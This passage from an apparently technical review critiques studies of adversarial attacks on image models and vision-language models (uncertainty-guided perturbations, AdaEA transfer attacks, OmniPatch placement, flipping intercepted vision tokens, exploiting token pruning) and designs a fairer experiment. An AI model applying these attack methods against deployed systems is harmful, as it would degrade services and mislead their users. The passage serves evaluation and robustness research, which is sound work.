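| Higher variance until the label changes, then lower | 65.13% | 71.60% | 81.05% |
| Higher loss and higher variance | 85.40% | 89.92% | 90.03% |

On two of the three datasets, attacks guided by variance alone did worse than attacks guided by the loss. The version that lowers the variance after the label changes did worst. Tuna and colleagues explain that the variance may peak beyond the decision boundary, so an attack that starts to lower it too early can return the image to its original class.

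It is surprising that the variance works as well as it does, since the attack never uses the loss. A simple approximation suggests why. With two classes, if $\mu$ is the average probability of the predicted class and the score $z$ varies slightly between runs, then

$$\mathrm{Var}[p] \approx \mu^2(1-\mu)^2\,\mathrm{Var}[z]$$

If the variance of the score stays the same, lowering the average probability from 0.99 to 0.9 makes the variance of the probability about 83 times as large. The easiest way to raise this variance is therefore usually to make the network less confident of its label, which is also what the loss gradient does. For one digit that Tuna and colleagues examined, the gradients of the variance and the loss had the same sign at 693 of the 784 pixels. Their attack can succeed without moving the input into an unfamiliar part of input space.

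The combined attack had the highest success rate on all three datasets, but the comparison favours it in two ways. One is that it can take larger steps. Where the two gradients have the same sign, it moves a pixel by $2\alpha$, while the other attacks move it by $\alpha$. Where the signs differ, the two changes cancel and the pixel stays the same. For the digit above, a combined step would change 693 pixels by $2\alpha$ and leave 91 unchanged.

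The combined attack therefore selects pixels where the two gradients agree, not pixels where the model is uncertain. On another digit, the loss and variance attacks changed the label after four steps, and the combined attack changed it after two. Tuna and colleagues regard this as proof that the combination is more effective, but an ordinary attack with steps twice as large might also change the label in two steps.

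The other advantage is extra computation. A loss step takes the equivalent of three forward passes. Adding the variance requires another 50 forward and 50 backward passes, which raises the total to the equivalent of 153 forward passes. An attacker could instead use the extra computation to take many more loss steps or restart the attack from dozens of random points. Tuna and colleagues tested neither alternative, so their gains of 2.0 to 7.1 percentage points don't show that the variance helps when computation is equal.

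### A perturbation that makes neurons more active

Some attacks add the same perturbation to every image. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Chaubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes methods that need sample images from those that need only the network. Researchers score both by the fooling rate, the share of images whose predicted label changes.

In *Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Prior Driven Uncertainty Approximation* (2019), Liu, Ji and colleagues present a method that needs no images. It feeds the perturbation alone into the network and makes the neurons in the convolutional layers respond as strongly as possible. They call this "virtual Epistemic uncertainty" because they assume that a network is more uncertain when more of its neurons are active. Despite the title, the method doesn't use predictive entropy or mutual information. They also start from a repeating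 texture, such as rows of circles, which they describe as a source of aleatoric uncertainty.

The fooling rates for two ImageNet classifiers show the contribution of each part. GD-UAP is an earlier method that also maximizes neuron activity:

| Method | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| GD-UAP | 45.47% | 35.59% |
| New activity objective | 48.46% | 38.87% |
| GD-UAP with texture | 51.63% | 63.71% |
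| New activity objective with texture | 53.09% | 65.84% |

Texture accounts for most of the improvement, especially on ResNet-50. Across the six networks tested, the new objective without texture improved on GD-UAP by an average of 3.8 percentage points.

Even this smaller gain may have little to do with uncertainty. Liu and colleagues used Monte Carlo dropout to average the activity over several versions of the network. When they replaced it with ordinary dropout or removed dropout, the attack worked about as well. A filter that smooths the gradient had a much larger effect. When they replaced it with one that kept fine detail, the fooling rate on ResNet-50 fell from 65.84% to 49.53%.

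Their premise that universal perturbations work by making a network uncertain is also doubtful, because Sun and colleagues found that such perturbations lowered the entropy of activity in the deep layers. This finding shows that strong activity need not be evenly spread, but it doesn't refute the premise, because the two papers measure different things.

### Fooling a model the attacker can't see

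An attacker often can't inspect the model he wants to fool, but he can make the attack on surrogate models and hope it transfers. He then wants changes that affect many models in the same way, so the places where his surrogates disagree may be poor targets.

Chen, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *An Adaptive Model Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, designed their attack, AdaEA, on this principle. Each of its steps does the following:

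- It computes the gradient of the loss for every surrogate.
- It tests how much a step along one surrogate's gradient raises the loss of the others, and gives more weight to surrogates whose gradients work well on other models.
- It compares the surrogates' gradients at every pixel and leaves the pixel unchanged if they conflict too strongly.

At each pixel, a gradient has three numbers, one for each colour. AdaEA measures how well two surrogates agree by the cosine similarity of these triples, which is 1 when they point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. It averages the similarity over all pairs of surrogates and excludes the pixel if the average is −0.3 or lower.

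With the four surrogates that Chen and colleagues normally used, this filter's threshold of −0.3 excludes a pixel only when the four gradient directions nearly cancel. The average can't fall below −1/3, which it reaches only when they cancel exactly. The filter can still help because the attack uses only the sign of the combined gradient, so a tiny and possibly meaningless remainder would otherwise move the pixel by a full step.

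Chen and colleagues generated their attacks with two convolutional networks and two vision transformers, and tested them on eight larger networks of both kinds. On CIFAR-10, AdaEA improved the average success rate by more than 15% compared with SVRE, an earlier ensemble attack. SVRE had improved on averaging the surrogates' outputs by only about 3%. AdaEA's gain comes from the weighting and the filter together, so it doesn't show how much excluding conflicting pixels helps.

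A small example shows why agreement and disagreement suit different aims. Suppose four linear classifiers each give an image a score of 2 for the correct label. The attacker may alter one of two patches, and the direction he chooses is the best one for network 1:

| | Patch C | Patch D |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the scores of networks 1 and 2 at full budget | −2.5 | −5 |
| Change in the scores of networks 3 and 4 at full budget | −2.5 | +5 |
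| Share of the budget needed to fool network 1 | 80% | 40% |
| Networks fooled at full budget | 4 | 2 |
| Mutual information after the attack (nats) | 0 | 0.593 |

An attacker who wants to fool network 1 should choose patch D, because it uses half as much of the budget. If his target is an unseen network that is equally likely to behave like any of the four, he should choose patch C, which always works, while patch D works only half the time.

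Someone looking for gaps in the training data would also examine patch D, since the data have evidently left its effect undetermined. But predictions for the unaltered image would not help them find it, as in the example of the two networks that rely on different regions. AdaEA also checks for this kind of disagreement between gradients, but only so that the attack can avoid it.

*A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) includes a method that attacks a Bayesian model to improve transfer to other models. The plausible models sampled from it could also be used to compute mutual information. However, an attacker seeking transfer wants a change that fools most of the sampled models, whereas high mutual information means that their predictions disagree.

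### Recent rules for choosing a place

*OmniPatch* (Aggarwal, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest recent example of using predictive entropy to choose where to attack an input. It attacks the segmentation of Cityscapes street scenes with a square patch of 200 by 200 pixels, 1.9% of the image. To place the patch, it first finds the class whose pixels have the highest average entropy in a vision transformer, which in these scenes is "pole". It then picks the centre of the patch at random from the most uncertain pixels in and around the poles.

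Aggarwal and colleagues report that placing a patch at a high-entropy pixel near a pole worked better than placing it in the centre of the image or at random. This supports using entropy to choose the location, but they did not test locations chosen by gradients, mutual information or ensemble disagreement. The comparison with random placement also does not separate the effect of entropy from the effect of being near a pole. Testing a patch at a random point near a pole would show whether the entropy of individual pixels matters.

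The measure of damage may also favour attacks on poles. It is the overlap between the predicted and true areas of each class, averaged over the 19 classes. Poles cover few pixels but count as much as the road, so an attack that ruins their labels can lower the score considerably while changing only a small part of the scene.

OmniPatch uses uncertainty to choose where to place the patch, but the rest of the method relies on it less. In the first stage of training, the loss gives more weight to pixels that the model classifies correctly on the clean image, much as Maag and Fischer drop confident errors. The second stage adds a convolutional network and adjusts the patch so that both models' gradients point in similar directions.

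*Vision Token Manipulation Attacks on Cloud-Edge Inference of Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of choosing where to attack under an equal budget, but none of them uses uncertainty. In the systems studied, a device turns an image into tokens and sends them to a language model on a remote server. The attacker intercepts the tokens and may alter 10% of them, but has no access to the model and so can't compute the entropy of its predictions.

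Their selection rule looks for the tokens whose alteration would most disrupt a simplified attention calculation, in which the tokens are compared only with each other. Tokens with large values tend to dominate this calculation, although later layers may cancel out their size, so the full rule adds a penalty for choosing them. The attack then reverses the sign of every number in the selected tokens. On OCRBench, a test of reading text in images, accuracy fell as follows:

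| Selection | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | InternVL3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 78.90% | 81.30% |
| Random tokens | 35.70% | 18.00% |
| Attention disruption | 34.60% | 16.30% |
| Attention disruption with penalty | 30.50% | 15.70% |

Attacking randomly chosen tokens caused most of the accuracy loss. For the Qwen model, it lowered accuracy by 43.2 percentage points, compared with 48.4 for the best selection rule. The kind of change mattered far more than the choice of tokens. When the attacker shuffled random tokens instead of reversing their signs, accuracy stayed at 77.60%.

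Across all six models and four benchmarks, the full rule lowered accuracy more than random selection in 16 of 24 comparisons, less in four, and equally in four. It took about 36 milliseconds per image and random selection took 0.06, though both are short compared with the time needed to send the tokens. A study of uncertainty would also need a comparison with random selection, because an attack on uncertain tokens could appear very successful even if attacking almost any tokens would work.

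The best place to attack can even be the one that seems least important. In *Less Is More — Until It Breaks*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attack vision-language models that save computation by discarding the image tokens with the least attention. They alter regions whose tokens originally rank low, so that the model keeps those tokens and discards the ones it needs. The attack barely affects the same model when it keeps all its tokens. An attacker who knows how a system discards information can therefore choose a target that they would not find from its uncertainty or its ordinary gradients.

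Researchers can also use entropy to choose which inputs to attack, rather than where to attack within an input. *Robust AI-ECG for Predicting Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction* (2025) describes a model that detects weak pumping of the heart from electrical recordings. During training, the researchers select the recordings with the highest predictive entropy and generate adversarial versions of them. They repeat the selection as the model changes so that they keep finding new weaknesses. This may be a sensible way to improve the model, but it doesn't show which part of a recording to attack.

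### An experiment that would decide the matter

None of these comparisons uses the same budget, attack and amount of computation for every selection rule. A decisive experiment would hold all three constant and change only the rule that selects the mask.

Every mask should contain exactly the same number of brightness values. An experimenter could test masks of 5%, 10%, 25% and 50% of each image, with the same limit on the change to each value. Projected gradient descent would then attack within each mask, with the same loss and step size. The masks should come from the following rules:

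- the gradient of predictive entropy
- the gradient of mutual information, estimated with Monte Carlo dropout
- the gradient of ensemble disagreement, estimated with separately trained networks
- the gradient of the score gap
- a mask network trained only on the attack loss
- the same mask network with an added uncertainty term
- chance

The two mask networks most directly test Dia and colleagues' claim, because they differ only in the uncertainty term. The experimenter should also try adding the entropy of the masked image instead of its mutual information. Repeating the experiment with maps that cover each region in turn could separate the effect of the measure from that of the map.

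A learned mask may select compact patches, while a random one scatters its values over the image, so the experiment should include both scattered random masks and random masks with the same patch sizes as the learned ones. It should use many random masks for each image and report both the average result and the best, because an attacker could try several and keep the one that works.

Some of the images should be known to be ambiguous, because otherwise entropy and mutual information may rank the images almost identically. People should agree beforehand on which new labels count as errors.

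The experiment needs both defended and undefended networks, but with different budgets. As the CIFAR-10 results show, an attack whose budget is informative for a defended network can reduce an undefended network's accuracy to zero whichever mask it uses. One solution is to reduce the budget until random masks fool the network on about half the images. Another is to record the smallest mask that succeeds on each image.

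The networks should also differ in how they were trained. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) compares image classifiers trained by ordinary supervised learning with ones trained by reinforcement learning. The reinforcement-trained classifiers had smaller gradients with less stable directions, and their predictions remained more uncertain even when an attack caused them to misclassify an image. A rule based on gradients might lose its advantage on such networks. To check for this, the experiment should include a random search such as Sparse-RS, which doesn't use gradients.

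The attack budget should include computation. Suppose each attack may use the equivalent of 1,000 forward passes per image, and a gradient step takes three. Selecting the mask once by the ordinary gradient leaves enough for 332 steps, while selecting it once by the gradient of mutual information with 50 dropout runs leaves enough for 283. Recomputing the mutual information map before every ten steps allows only 50 steps, after which too little computation remains for another map. The experiment should separately report the computation used to train a mask network or an ensemble, since an attacker can reuse either on many images.

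The experimenter should train every network several times, from different random starting points, and attack the same images with every rule. Suppose two rules lead to different outcomes on 6% of 1,000 images, and one causes 2 percentage points more errors than the other. The standard error of the difference is about 0.8 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference for that network. If the difference disappears when the network is trained from another starting point, it is only weak evidence that one rule is better.

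Finally, the experiment should test each altered image on networks that were not used to make it. This would show whether masks based on ensemble disagreement work well on the original target but transfer poorly, as the example of the two patches suggests.

A separate comparison should cover attackers who can see a model's probabilities but not its gradients. Such an attacker could cover each part of an image in turn and record how the entropy changes. The same queries also show how the probability of the correct label changes, so entropy would be worth using only if it selected better regions to attack than that probability does.
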